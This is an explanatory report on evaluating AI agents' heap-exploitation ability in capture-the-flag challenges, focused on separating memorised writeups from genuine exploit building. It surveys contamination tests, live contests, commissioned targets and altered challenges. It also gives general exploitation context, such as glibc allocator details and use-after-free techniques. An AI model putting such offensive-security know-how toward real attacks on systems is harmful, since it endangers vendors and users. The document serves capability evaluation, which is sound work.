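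The team read the title, description and discussion of the source pull requests for all 75 cases. Only three discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the answer that the benchmark's annotators had assigned. The team then tested for memorised text. They selected the 19 pull requests that predated the models' cutoffs, were written by people, were long enough and had no boilerplate. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to complete each one with web access and tools off. Of the 38 attempts, 31 did not match the original, six were refusals or empty replies (all from GPT-5.5), and one matched for ten tokens (word fragments). In that case the description repeated its title, which was already in the prompt.

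Shi and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful evidence of memorisation. The audit is their stronger evidence, because a model can't remember an answer that nobody had published. The completion test covers 19 texts and two of the nine models in the study. For a heap challenge, an audit would usually find the answer in a published writeup, so the evaluator would have to rely on the weaker completion test. The VEX-Bench audit will also go out of date, because the team planned to include its labels in the released files, where later models can train on them.

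Most heap solving scripts open with the same few helper functions, and many writeups explain a technique in nearly the words of how2heap, so a model could complete either passage without having seen the writeup. The evaluator should end the excerpt just before details specific to the challenge, and run the same test on writeups that appeared after the model's release. If the model does equally well on those, it is guessing from convention.

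If a model continues a specific passage exactly, it trained on that writeup or a copy of it. If it fails, that rules out little more than word-for-word memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) stresses that contamination also includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of a test item. A model can forget the wording of the *notekeeper* writeup but still remember the plan, which is all it needs to recall the solution.

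### Comparing success before and after the cutoff

Another way to check exposure is to compare a model's scores on challenges from before and after its training cutoff. If it does better on the earlier ones, memory may explain the gap. The exposure record supplies the dates, so the comparison takes almost no extra work once the test has run.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff. All the models did better on pre-cutoff problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the pattern was mixed or reversed for some other contests. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluated eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months and found no drop after the cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15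 models did as well or better on the later questions, but GPT-5.4 had only three later questions.

Small groups are the usual weakness. Suppose an agent solves 18 of 30 heap challenges from before the cutoff and 4 of 10 from after it, or 60% against 40%. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.35$$

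The data therefore fit anything from a 15-point disadvantage on older challenges to a 55-point advantage.

More challenges would narrow the interval but would not show what caused the gap. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) notes of its own comparison that when the two groups may differ in difficulty, an interval for the observed difference does not bound the effect of contamination. The problem is acute for heap challenges because newer ones tend to run on newer glibc versions, which have safe-linking and lack the malloc hooks. An agent with no memory of any writeup could still do worse on them. The same doubt applies to the lower live-contest scores in *CTFusion* (2026).

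Comparing only challenges with the same glibc version and a similar number of human solves helps. Even then, a gap is evidence about the group and doesn't show which solves came from memory. If there is no gap, memory may not have helped, the groups may have been too small, or post-training may have exposed the model to the later challenges too.

An evaluator can also split challenges by whether a solution is public, regardless of date. *AICrypto* (2025) did this for 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Models did no better on those 85, and if anything slightly worse. This is some evidence that public solutions didn't inflate the scores, but the other 65 may have had unofficial writeups, and cryptography challenges differ from heap challenges.

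### Statistical detectors

Researchers have also built membership inference tests, which use a model's probabilities to judge whether a given text was in its training set. A typical test compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability assigned by a similar model that never saw it. If the first probability is much higher, the model probably trained on the text. Many providers of hosted models don't release these probabilities, so an outside evaluator often can't run the tests.

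Where researchers can run membership tests, the tests work poorly on individual documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training data are public, so the results could be checked. With a pool in which half the documents had been in training, one standard test identified only 48 of 1,982 scientific papers at the chosen limit on false discoveries. Works that appeared four to eight times started to become detectable, so how2heap, which exists in many copies, might be easier to detect than a single player's writeup.

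Heap writeups also resemble one another, which makes membership inference tests harder to interpret. Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flag texts that are merely similar to something in the training set. They concluded that a test can identify a memorised cluster of texts but not which of them the model saw. A positive result for the *notekeeper* writeup might therefore mean only that the model had read other use-after-free writeups.

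Later training may also weaken the signal, though the evidence is mixed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that 89% of the effect survived OLMo 2's post-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten detectors on models that had trained on benchmark questions and answers, and concluded that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful responses, conceals the contamination. Both may be right, since the first studied pre-training documents and the second studied fine-tuning on test questions. Current agents have usually had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so a negative result is hard to trust.

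The main problem with these detectors is that they can't show how an agent solved a particular challenge. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that contamination detectors work on statistics for a whole benchmark, not on individual solves. Even a perfect detector would show only that the model had read the *notekeeper* writeup, and the agent might still have solved the challenge by studying the program.

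### What a writeup is worth

If the record shows that a writeup exists, the evaluator will want to know how much it could have helped, and CTF-Dojo has the best available measurement of this. Zhuo and colleagues ran six models on all 658 challenges, first with only the description and then with a matched writeup added to the prompt where one existed. They removed the flags from the writeups and told the models to use the text as inspiration. The average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217, and the largest relative gain was 64%.

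The effect was more concentrated than the average suggests. Only 150 challenges had a writeup, so if results on the rest stayed about the same, the 49 extra solves came from those 150, which would be a gain of roughly 33 percentage points.

For binary exploitation, the category that includes heap challenges, the gains were smaller in absolute terms. These are the percentages solved out of 163 challenges:

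| Model | Description only | With matched writeups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8 | 4.9 |

These gains are not a direct measure of how much a model benefits from remembering a writeup. The hint is complete, and two of the researchers had checked that it belonged to the right challenge. A memory may be partial, mixed with the solution to another program, or not recalled at all. A wrong memory can also do harm. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six agent systems, three improved, mainly because the retrieved text had not fitted the target. Unlike the hint, though, a memory can include the flag.

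There is also a problem with the baseline. The models had probably trained on some of these writeups already, so the runs without hints include whatever memory contributed. Let $S$ be the score a model would get with no memory of the challenges, $B$ its ordinary score and $H$ its score with hints. Then

$$H - S = (B - S) + (H - B)$$

CTF-Dojo measured $H - B$, the gain from reading the writeup. Its experiment can't isolate $B - S$, the share due to recall. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, because a model that remembered every writeup perfectly would gain nothing from reading them again.

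An evaluator can repeat the comparison with a current model and the planned targets. A large gain from the writeup suggests that the model hadn't memorized the solution or couldn't recall it unaided. If the writeup adds nothing to an already high score, the model may be skilled enough not to need it or may have memorized it.

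## Testing on targets that have no published solution

Even a careful exposure record can miss a writeup. An evaluator can avoid that problem with a fresh target, for which no solution was public when the model was trained or tested. Success on a fresh target rules out answer recall and solution recall but not technique recall, so testing for construction still requires a target on which the published methods fail.

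### Where fresh targets come from

The easiest source of targets is a contest that is still running, because the organisers write and host the challenges. *CTFusion* counted 192 online contests on CTFtime between January and August 2025, more than five a week. The number of teams that solve each challenge gives a rough measure of its difficulty. But players usually start posting solutions within days of the end, and the evaluator can't choose the challenges, so one weekend may bring four heap challenges on a recent glibc and the next none. The evaluator also needs the organisers' consent, since some contests welcome AI agents and others ban them.

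An evaluator can instead pay experts to write new challenges and keep them private. Peng and colleagues report that XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking agents, hired penetration-testing firms to write original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark. Those challenges test web security, but the approach suits heap exploitation particularly well because the evaluator can choose the bug, the glibc version and the mitigations, and can ask for a program on which the standard methods fail. The main drawback is that it takes up the time of the few people who can write such a program and prove it solvable.

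Somebody has to judge the difficulty of a commissioned challenge before anyone has tried it. Irregular, a security company that sells tests of this kind to AI developers, has published its scoring method. *Introducing SOLVE* calls it a framework for making a judgement and "not an objective score". *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole attacks. It says that the test's writers score it from 0 to 10 before any AI system attempts it, and a colleague reviews the score. A newcomer to security research should manage anything below 4, while a score of 9 or more calls for top skills. The scale refers to difficulty for humans because difficulty for models is a less established idea.

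Bugs that became public after the model's release are a third source of targets. They are easy to find, but someone has to rebuild the vulnerable version and confirm that an attack is possible. C and C++ programs have plenty of heap bugs, but many of these programs use an allocator other than glibc's, so their bugs may be a poor test of the techniques in how2heap. The patch and advisory are online, so the evaluator must block internet access. Public severity ratings are a poor guide to difficulty because they describe how much harm a bug could do, and a very harmful bug can be easy to exploit.

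Finally, an evaluator can test the agent on current software with no known bugs. This option protects best against remembered solutions but is the most expensive.

| Source | Main cost | Stays fresh until | Difficulty | Coverage of heap bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest | Agent runs on a fixed schedule | Players post solutions, often within days | Organisers' estimate, then solve counts | Whatever the contest includes |
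| Commissioned challenge | Expert time | Someone publishes or leaks it | Author's estimate, with review | The evaluator's choice |
| Bug disclosed after the model's release | Rebuilding the vulnerable version | A developer trains a newer model | Rarely known in advance | Good, but often outside glibc |
| Real system with no known bug | Hosting, long runs, expert review, reporting bugs to vendors | Someone discloses the bug | A prediction, checked afterwards | Unpredictable, since the agent chooses the bug |

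### CTFusion's live contests

The most detailed public comparison of fresh and old challenges comes from *CTFusion*. If several agents enter a public contest as separate teams, they clutter the rankings that human players care about. If they share one account, the contest site marks a challenge as solved after the first success, and the other agents can no longer attempt it from scratch.

The team addressed this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the contest site. Agents fetch the challenge files through a server in the same system and submit their flags to the proxy, which records each agent's progress separately. When an agent submits the first correct flag for a challenge, the proxy passes it on to the contest. The proxy checks later submissions against that flag itself and reports each result only to the agent that sent it. The agents therefore appear to the contest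 site as a single team, and a challenge that one agent has solved still appears unsolved to agents that haven't solved it. The system works with CTFd, the software used by at least 45 of the 192 contests.

The team entered five contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each pairing had three attempts per challenge, costing up to about $3 each, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For comparison, the same pairings attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which collects contest problems from 2017 to 2023.

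| Model and agent | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 | Live contests, of 176 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) | 5.4 |
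| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% | 8.2 |

The counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages the team published. The team reported the figure of 180 but not the total of 176 challenges. Four of the five contests had 16, 31, 55 and 37 challenges, and every contest had between 16 and 55, so the total is between 155 and 194. Only 176 in that range reproduces the published percentages, so the fifth contest, ScriptCTF, had 37 challenges.

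With these counts, the usual approximate 95% interval for the best pairing, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, is

$$0.098 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.194 \times 0.806}{180} + \frac{0.097 \times 0.903}{176}} \approx 0.098 \pm 0.072$$

or roughly 2.5 to 17 points. For the pairing with the smallest gap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER, the interval runs from about zero to 11 points. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every challenge as an independent draw. Challenges from the same contest share organisers and a general level of difficulty, and there were only five contests. The contests' deadlines also kept the team from repeating the runs often enough to measure how much the results vary by chance.

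Still, all six pairings scored higher on the older set, and for most of them the older score is about double the live one. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which the team takes as a sign that old benchmarks inflate scores without changing the ranking. The evidence for a stable ranking is thin. Across the two agent programs, GPT-4.1 had 26 live solves out of 352, Gemini 22 and Claude 18, so a few lucky runs could have changed the order.

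### What the study says about binary exploitation

The appendices break down the NYU CTF Bench results by category. For binary exploitation, which includes heap challenges, the success rates were:

| Model | With EnIGMA | With D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 11.8% |

The average solve rate for binary exploitation was 10.8%, compared with 18.4% for reverse engineering and 26.7% for miscellaneous puzzles. The percentages are consistent with a set of 34 challenges, of which the weakest pairing solved two and the strongest six. The breakdown covers only the older benchmark, so it can't show whether the gap between old and live challenges was larger for binary exploitation than for other categories. The binary exploitation category also combines heap bugs with simpler attacks on the stack, the memory that holds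 a program's function calls. One of the solved problems, *target_practice*, asked the player for an address and jumped to it. The program contained a function that printed the flag, so an agent could solve the problem without knowing anything about allocators.

Many of the failures had little to do with exploitation skill. Across all categories of the older benchmark, 45% of the failed attempts reached the spending limit and 30% hung, for example in a script that never finished. In binary exploitation, the agents often waited for output that the program never printed. An agent that remembered the right method could fail this way too, so a low score on either set doesn't show that the model lacked the solution.

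### Why the gap is not a measure of recall

It is tempting to read the 9.8 points as the part of the old score that came from memory. For that to be right, the two sets would have to be equally hard for an agent with no memory of either. Let $O$ be the agent's score on the old challenges, $L$ its score on the live ones, and $U$ the score it would have had on the old challenges if it had never seen their solutions. Then

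$$O - L = (O - U) + (U - L)$$

The first bracket is the effect of remembering particular solutions, and the second is the difference in difficulty. The study measured $O$ and $L$, but nobody can observe $U$ directly. If $U$ were 14%, recall would account for a little over half of the gap, and if $U$ were 19%, recall would account for almost none of it.

The team acknowledges that it can't separate these effects cleanly. To compare difficulty, it used CTFtime's event weights, which reflect how strongly teams compete in an event and how the community votes on it. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the older ones 31.6. The team calls the two broadly comparable but says the live contests were harder on average by this measure. If they were harder, some of the gap would exist even without recall.

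An event's weight is a poor guide to how well agents will do. UIUCTF had the highest weight of the five events, 69.4, and all six pairings earned a place in its rankings. SekaiCTF had a weight of 55, and only one pairing earned a place. CubeCTF had a weight of about 25, yet two pairings earned no place there, and only 35% of the human teams solved anything, compared with 65% at UIUCTF. A weight describes a whole event, and a demanding event can include easy warm-up problems.

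Human performance on individual challenges is a better measure of difficulty. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the benchmark Cybench rates each of its 40 tasks by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. An evaluator could match old and new heap challenges on this solve time and on glibc version.

Matching challenges by solve time works less well for contests held now, because many human teams use AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams at the 2026 DiceCTF contest openly credited AI agents for early solves, and that solve times dropped unusually fast in the opening minutes. A heap challenge that took the first team six hours in 2021 might take an AI-assisted team twenty minutes today. Matching by solve time would therefore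 pair the old challenge with a much harder new one and overstate the share due to recall.

How hard a challenge is for people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave the same new challenges to human teams and AI agents, and found that the two groups did not always struggle with the same ones. Agents found cryptography and forensics comparatively easy, while people had the advantage in reverse engineering. Matching challenges on human solves therefore only partly controls for difficulty.

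### Live results with newer models

CTFusion tested models from 2024 and 2025, and its 6.3% is no longer a sensible estimate of what agents can do on new challenges. Tang and colleagues ran agents on 17 previously unreleased challenges written for a 24-hour university contest. The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 at a cost of about $96 and would have finished second among the human teams. The choice of agent program mattered a great deal, since the Cybench agent solved only 3 with the same model. The contest had no binary exploitation category, so the results don't directly measure heap exploitation.

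A contest at Florida State University in November 2025 comes closer, since its challenges emphasised binary exploitation and web security. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an autonomous system that won it. The system solved 26 challenges, against 24 for the next highest total, and scored 215 points, against 205 for the second-placed team. Most participants were students who had taken the same course, and only 22 teams solved anything. The paper presents the win as a demonstration that the approach is feasible and does not claim an advantage over human experts.

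The 2026 DiceCTF qualifying round was a harder test. Macaulay and colleagues regard its binary exploitation set as one of the most difficult anywhere, and report that AI models solved almost all of it. The exception was a Linux kernel problem, the hardest in the category. They also say that models are now reliable on most standard stack and heap challenges. They base this on what they observed within the contest scene, and give no solve counts for the category or record of how much the human players helped. Still, "almost all" is so far from CTFusion's figures that only a very large error could reconcile the two.

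Macaulay and colleagues think agents can solve standard heap challenges because these are the most common kind and so have the most writeups, which "are exactly what a model trains on". Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from spring 2026, likewise links a jump in exploitation ability over three or four months to the many CTF writeups that models have learned from. If these accounts are right, the agents succeeded through technique recall. The programs were new, so the agents had no published solution to remember, but their training data contained many examples of the methods. DiceCTF would then be good evidence of misuse risk, but weaker evidence of how agents perform on software where the published methods fail.

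### An unknown bug in QuickJS

An evaluator with a previously unknown bug can test exploit-building without waiting for a contest. Heelan did this with a bug that one of his own agents had found in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. SourcePulse's *anamnesis-release*, a directory entry for his test code, lists the bug as a use-after-free, the same type as the one in *notekeeper*. The test did not cover bug-finding. According to *Anamnesis*, the documentation for the code, the agents started with a report of the bug and an input that triggers it.

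Heelan set up six scenarios, which combined different defences with different goals, such as starting a command shell or writing a file. He ran agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten times each, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which costs about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits, mostly in under an hour per scenario. The hardest scenario needed a larger budget, and the successful run used 50 million tokens and took just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

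The agents had no public exploit to recall, and they turned the bug into a primitive by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. At least for that step, this is stronger evidence of building something new than any contest score. However, the evidence comes from one bug in one program, and Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox.

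Spending also explains some of the difference from CTFusion's results. Constructing a new method usually involves several wrong ideas, and a $3 attempt leaves little room for even one. A low spending limit therefore favours agents that already know the method, which is a problem in a test meant to exclude recall. Heelan wants AI developers to report how many tokens they spent on a real target and how many exploits resulted, even if there were none. A failure after billions of tokens is more informative than one after $3, which may only mean that the money ran out.

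### FrontierCyber and real systems with no known bug

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (2026) leaves the bug-finding to the agent as well. It covers phones, routers, databases and networks, along with widely used software such as FFmpeg, ImageMagick, PostgreSQL and Redis. Irregular plants no bugs and gives no hints. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, and the agent has to work out how to reach the goal. A hidden value, much like a flag, confirms success because it becomes visible only once the agent reaches the goal.

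Since nobody knows the solution, nobody knows how hard the challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty before the run and places each challenge in one of four bands, Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction uses features that a security engineer would consider anyway. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* lists several of them:

- the programming language
- how much of the code the agent can see
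- how many people have already searched the system for bugs, and how often they found any
- how many steps an attack is likely to need
- the strength of the defences

After the run, Irregular compares the prediction with what the models managed. It also gives credit for partial progress, such as finding a real bug without reaching the goal. It detects partial progress by planting markers, such as an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser shouldn't be able to see other apps. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

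The second pass has a weakness as a test of recall. If a program has an unknown heap bug that can be exploited with a standard how2heap method, models will solve it quickly. An evaluator who then lowers the rating is treating current models' familiarity with the method as a property of the program. Irregular assesses the route the agent took as well as whether it succeeded, and uses human experts to interpret the runs, which should help. The company also judges capability across the whole set of challenges, so no single prediction has to be right.

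Irregular has published the design and some early observations but no table of scores. For now, these observations are a company's claims about its own product. It says that models solved some challenges, made partial progress on others and found previously unknown bugs, which it is reporting to the vendors. It also says that in one phone challenge a model combined several bugs to reach private information.

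FrontierCyber's coverage of heap exploitation is hard to predict, because agents can choose any route and may choose one that avoids the heap. Much of the listed software is in C or C++, so heap bugs are plausible, but Redis on Linux normally doesn't use glibc's allocator. To measure heap exploitation with this kind of test, an evaluator would have to check afterwards which bug each agent used. The private tests in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* are narrower. Experts write each one to test a single skill, such as binary exploitation, and the company keeps them unpublished to limit memorisation. Irregular reports steady improvement on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months, so models are unlikely to owe all their progress to memorising public challenges, though outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

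### How freshness expires

Whether a target is fresh depends on the model and the date. An evaluator can therefore save the files from a contest and use them later to test models released before the contest, if the agent has no internet access.

This method works only while the older model is available. CTFusion later tested agents with instructions not to rely on remembered solutions, but by then the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. Nobody can repeat CTFusion's live test under the original conditions either, because the contests are over and any model released since may have trained on the writeups.

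Publishing a test also makes it less useful for evaluating later models. Heelan put his code, the agents' exploits and explanations of them online so that others could check the work, and later models may learn from all three. Tang and colleagues planned to release their 17 challenges once their paper was out. This openness is good scientific practice, but it means that outsiders can usually verify a result only with a target that later models may already have seen. An evaluator can hold back some challenges of the same type for later models, though readers then have to trust results they cannot check.

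Testing a model on a private challenge can leak the challenge. When an agent uses a hosted model, the program, the agent's notes and any working exploit pass through the model developer's servers. Before the first run, the evaluator should check that the contract forbids the developer to train on this data. Otherwise, once one model solves a commissioned heap challenge, its successor could be trained on the solution.

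Once an agent finds a bug in a real system and the vendor fixes it, the advisory and patch become public, and a test of discovery becomes a test of exploiting a known bug. FrontierCyber handles this with snapshots, which record the challenges, software versions, scoring rules and date of each evaluation. Even so, Irregular says that a June run of one model and a September run of another on the same snapshot are not comparable, because the challenges may have become easier in between.

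An evaluator who wants to follow progress from one model to the next can reuse the same heap challenges or write new ones each time. Reusing them keeps the difficulty constant but lets later models benefit from anything about them that has leaked or been published. New challenges avoid this problem, but a higher score may then mean only that the new set was easier.

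## Altering known targets so that a remembered solution fails

An evaluator who can't get enough fresh targets can alter a known one so that it keeps the original bug and remains solvable, but the published solution no longer works. This also allows a closer comparison than comparing old challenges with new ones. The old and live challenges in *CTFusion* were different programs, whereas an altered *notekeeper* can differ from the original by one change.

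Some changes to a target invalidate far more of a remembered solution than others. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the agent must still work out.

| Change to *notekeeper* | What stops working | What the agent must work out anew | What it can still remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flag, name and description | The flag in the writeup | Nothing about the attack | The script, the steps and the technique |
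| New note sizes, program recompiled | The exact script | Sizes and addresses | The steps and the technique |
| New program around the same bug | The steps as the writeup gives them | Where the bug is and how to reach it | The technique |
| glibc 2.34 or later | The overwritten malloc hook, and list corruption without a heap address | How to learn a heap address, and what to overwrite instead | Techniques published for newer versions |
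| A different allocator | Methods that rely on glibc's records | How the allocator stores and reuses blocks | General ideas, and anything published on that allocator |
| Different defences | Whichever step the defence blocks | A way past the defence | Published ways past it |

The last row is hard to place because a defence may block only one line of one script or rule out most known methods. Evaluators can combine the changes. Every altered target should at least have a new flag.

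### New names and a new flag

The evaluator should keep a record of the old flag after replacing it. If the old flag was a random string and an agent later submits it, the agent almost certainly remembered it, unless someone left a copy in the test environment.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remembered the flags of 88 reverse engineering challenges, in which the player works out what a compiled program does. It did not cover heap challenges. Models were asked for each flag from the challenge description alone. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a contest for beginners, which is consistent with two out of 27. No model gave an exact flag for any of the NYU challenges. Up to a quarter of the picoCTF answers shared four consecutive characters with the real flag, but a good guess can do that too.

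The team then renamed the challenges or reworded their descriptions, without changing the programs, and re-ran three models on the challenges each had solved. On picoCTF, solve rates fell by at most 5 percentage points. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7's rate fell by 7.7 points under either change. A Codex model's rate fell by 18.8 points after renaming and 12.5 after rewording, and GPT-5's fell by 30 after renaming and 25 after rewording.

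If memory caused these drops, the pattern is odd, because the models could recite a few picoCTF flags but no NYU flags, yet the changes lowered scores mainly on the NYU set. Chance may explain much of the pattern. Benkraouda and colleagues gave each model one attempt per challenge and then repeated only the successes, so the score could only fall. Suppose an agent always solves ten challenges and solves another ten with a 40% chance each. Its first run solves about 14. If it tries the same 14 again, unaltered, it will solve about 11.6, a drop of 17 points. picoCTF is easier, so fewer of its solves are lucky and fewer disappear on a second try. The percentages also fit groups as small as 13, 16 and 20 challenges, in which case Opus 4.7 lost only one. An evaluator can see how much of a drop is due to chance by also running the unaltered challenges a second time.

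In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) took five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection for teaching software security, and replaced the variable and function names in the source code with numbered labels. Another model then prompted each of five models, for up to 15 rounds, to write and improve an attack. None of the five produced a working attack on any renamed exercise, although GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt.

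The failure would suggest recall if the same models had done well on the original labs. Jin and colleagues did run the originals as a control, after removing the comments that guide students. These are the total mistakes across the five labs:

| Model | Original labs | Renamed labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 13 | 15 |
| Dolphin Mistral (7B) | 6 | 12 |
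| Dolphin Phi (2.7B) | 12 | 17 |

The researchers write that every model did worse on the renamed labs, partly because some may have solved two of the originals. By the number of mistakes, however, GPT-4o did slightly better after the renaming and GPT-4o mini did the same. Only Dolphin Mistral did much worse, making twice as many mistakes, and the researchers suspect that it had been trained on SEED Labs material. Their guess is reasonable, but it rests on one small model and five labs.

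The study provides little evidence about current agents. Its models date from 2024 and could not run their own code, which is how an agent today would find one or two errors. None of the labs involves the heap. Renaming a variable changes no byte count or step of the attack, so a model that remembered a full solution could have submitted it for the renamed lab and succeeded. A model that fails after renaming may have needed the familiar names to recognise the program, or may find code harder to read without them.

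For a heap challenge, changing names in the source code usually does even less, because organisers normally hand out a compiled program and often strip the internal names from it. The agent sees the file name, the description and the menu, so those are the parts to change.

### New numbers, and several rounds of grading

The script in the *notekeeper* writeup contains many numbers, such as note sizes and the distances between functions in the library file. If the evaluator changes the maximum note size, reorders a note's fields and recompiles the program, some of those numbers become wrong. An agent that remembers the plan can still follow it but has to measure those values again.

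A small change to a target's note size may not defeat a remembered script, because glibc rounds each request up to one of a fixed set of block sizes. Notes of 100 and 104 bytes get blocks of the same size, so a script written for one will probably work for the other. A large change can alter more than the evaluator intended. By default, the per-thread cache on 64-bit systems doesn't hold blocks from requests above 1,032 bytes, so a *notekeeper* with a larger minimum than that would need a different method and become a different challenge.

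An evaluator can also change the memory layout and secrets each time an agent submits an attack program. In ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark by Lee and Brumley, the agent can submit any number of times. The grader runs each submission in three rounds, rearranging memory and picking new secrets before each one. To test whether the program can read memory, for example, the grader stores a new random number at a new location and checks whether the program returns it. The program gets credit for an ability only if it passes all three rounds. The grader receives the results through a separate channel, so a program can't pass by printing the expected answer.

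A review of the records after the runs found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses. None received credit, because an address that was right in one round was wrong in the next. Not all of these were cases of recall. Some agents had pasted in an address they leaked in an earlier attempt, and others had guessed. Lee and Brumley give the example 0x12345678, which looks like a placeholder.

Lee and Brumley also ask whether they observed memorisation, since the bugs are public and writeups exist. They saw agents recall techniques. In the runs that reliably reached the middle stages, agents read the patch, identified the rule that the bug breaks, and built primitives from general patterns they knew. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, only that the grader doesn't reward it.

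An exploit copied word for word would score poorly because it predates the grader's own checks and so would never call them. But an agent that remembered the steps of a public exploit could rewrite it around those checks, and a program that measures its addresses as it runs will pass every round, whether or not the idea was remembered. The instructions told models that they had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore what they thought they knew, but such instructions are a weak safeguard.

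Randomisation therefore stops a model from using remembered numbers, but not remembered steps. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 41 bugs, while none of the other eight models ran code of its choosing on any of them in the main setup. Copied addresses cannot explain this gap, because they earned no credit. It is not known how much Mythos Preview relied on what it had read about those 18 bugs.

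Evaluators can borrow the design for *notekeeper* by asking for the agent's script as well as the flag. They would run the script several times against new copies of the program, each with a new flag and a random number of extra blocks already on the heap. A working but unreliable attack may then get no credit, a drawback Lee and Brumley accept for their benchmark. Real attackers can often try again, so an evaluator who wants to estimate misuse risk might prefer to give credit for a single success in several rounds and report the success rate.

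### A new program around the same bug

The evaluator could also turn *notekeeper* into an appointment book. Cancelling an appointment frees its block, but a list of reminders keeps the old address, so the use-after-free is still there. The agent can no longer copy the sequence of menu options from the 2021 writeup, so it has to find the bug, learn which actions request memory, and work out how to control the sizes of those requests. If it recognises a textbook use-after-free on glibc 2.31, it can still apply the technique from how2heap.

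Writing such variants by hand is slow. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that generates them from challenges written in Python. It produces 24 versions of each challenge, counting the original, by changing names, inserting code that never runs, adding comments, or running the result through an obfuscator. These changes alter how the code looks but not what it does, and the tool checks every version by running the challenge's reference solution.

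The team made families from 16 easy challenges and gave them to 13 configurations of nine models, with five attempts each. Each row below therefore rests on 1,040 attempts:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names replaced | 97.3% |
| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Unused conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Unused loops added | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of insertion combined | 64.0% |
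| Names replaced, then all four combined | 55.7% |
| Scrambled | 28.4% |

Unlike the renaming experiment in *Reveree*, this one measured the originals under the same conditions as the variants, so chance can't account for the large drops. Replacing the names had almost no effect, which is further reason to doubt that these agents rely on familiar names.

Memory is unlikely to explain the larger drops either. The reference solution works on every version, so a remembered one should in principle work too. The agents' problem was the amount of work. Reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens caused 97.9% of failures, and submitting wrong flags caused only 1.1%. The agents made 8,776 tool calls on the combined insertions, compared with 4,440 on the originals, mostly because they were searching through longer files. Honarvar and colleagues say that larger budgets would be worth testing. An evaluator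 who alters a target should raise the limits enough for an agent to finish the extra reading.

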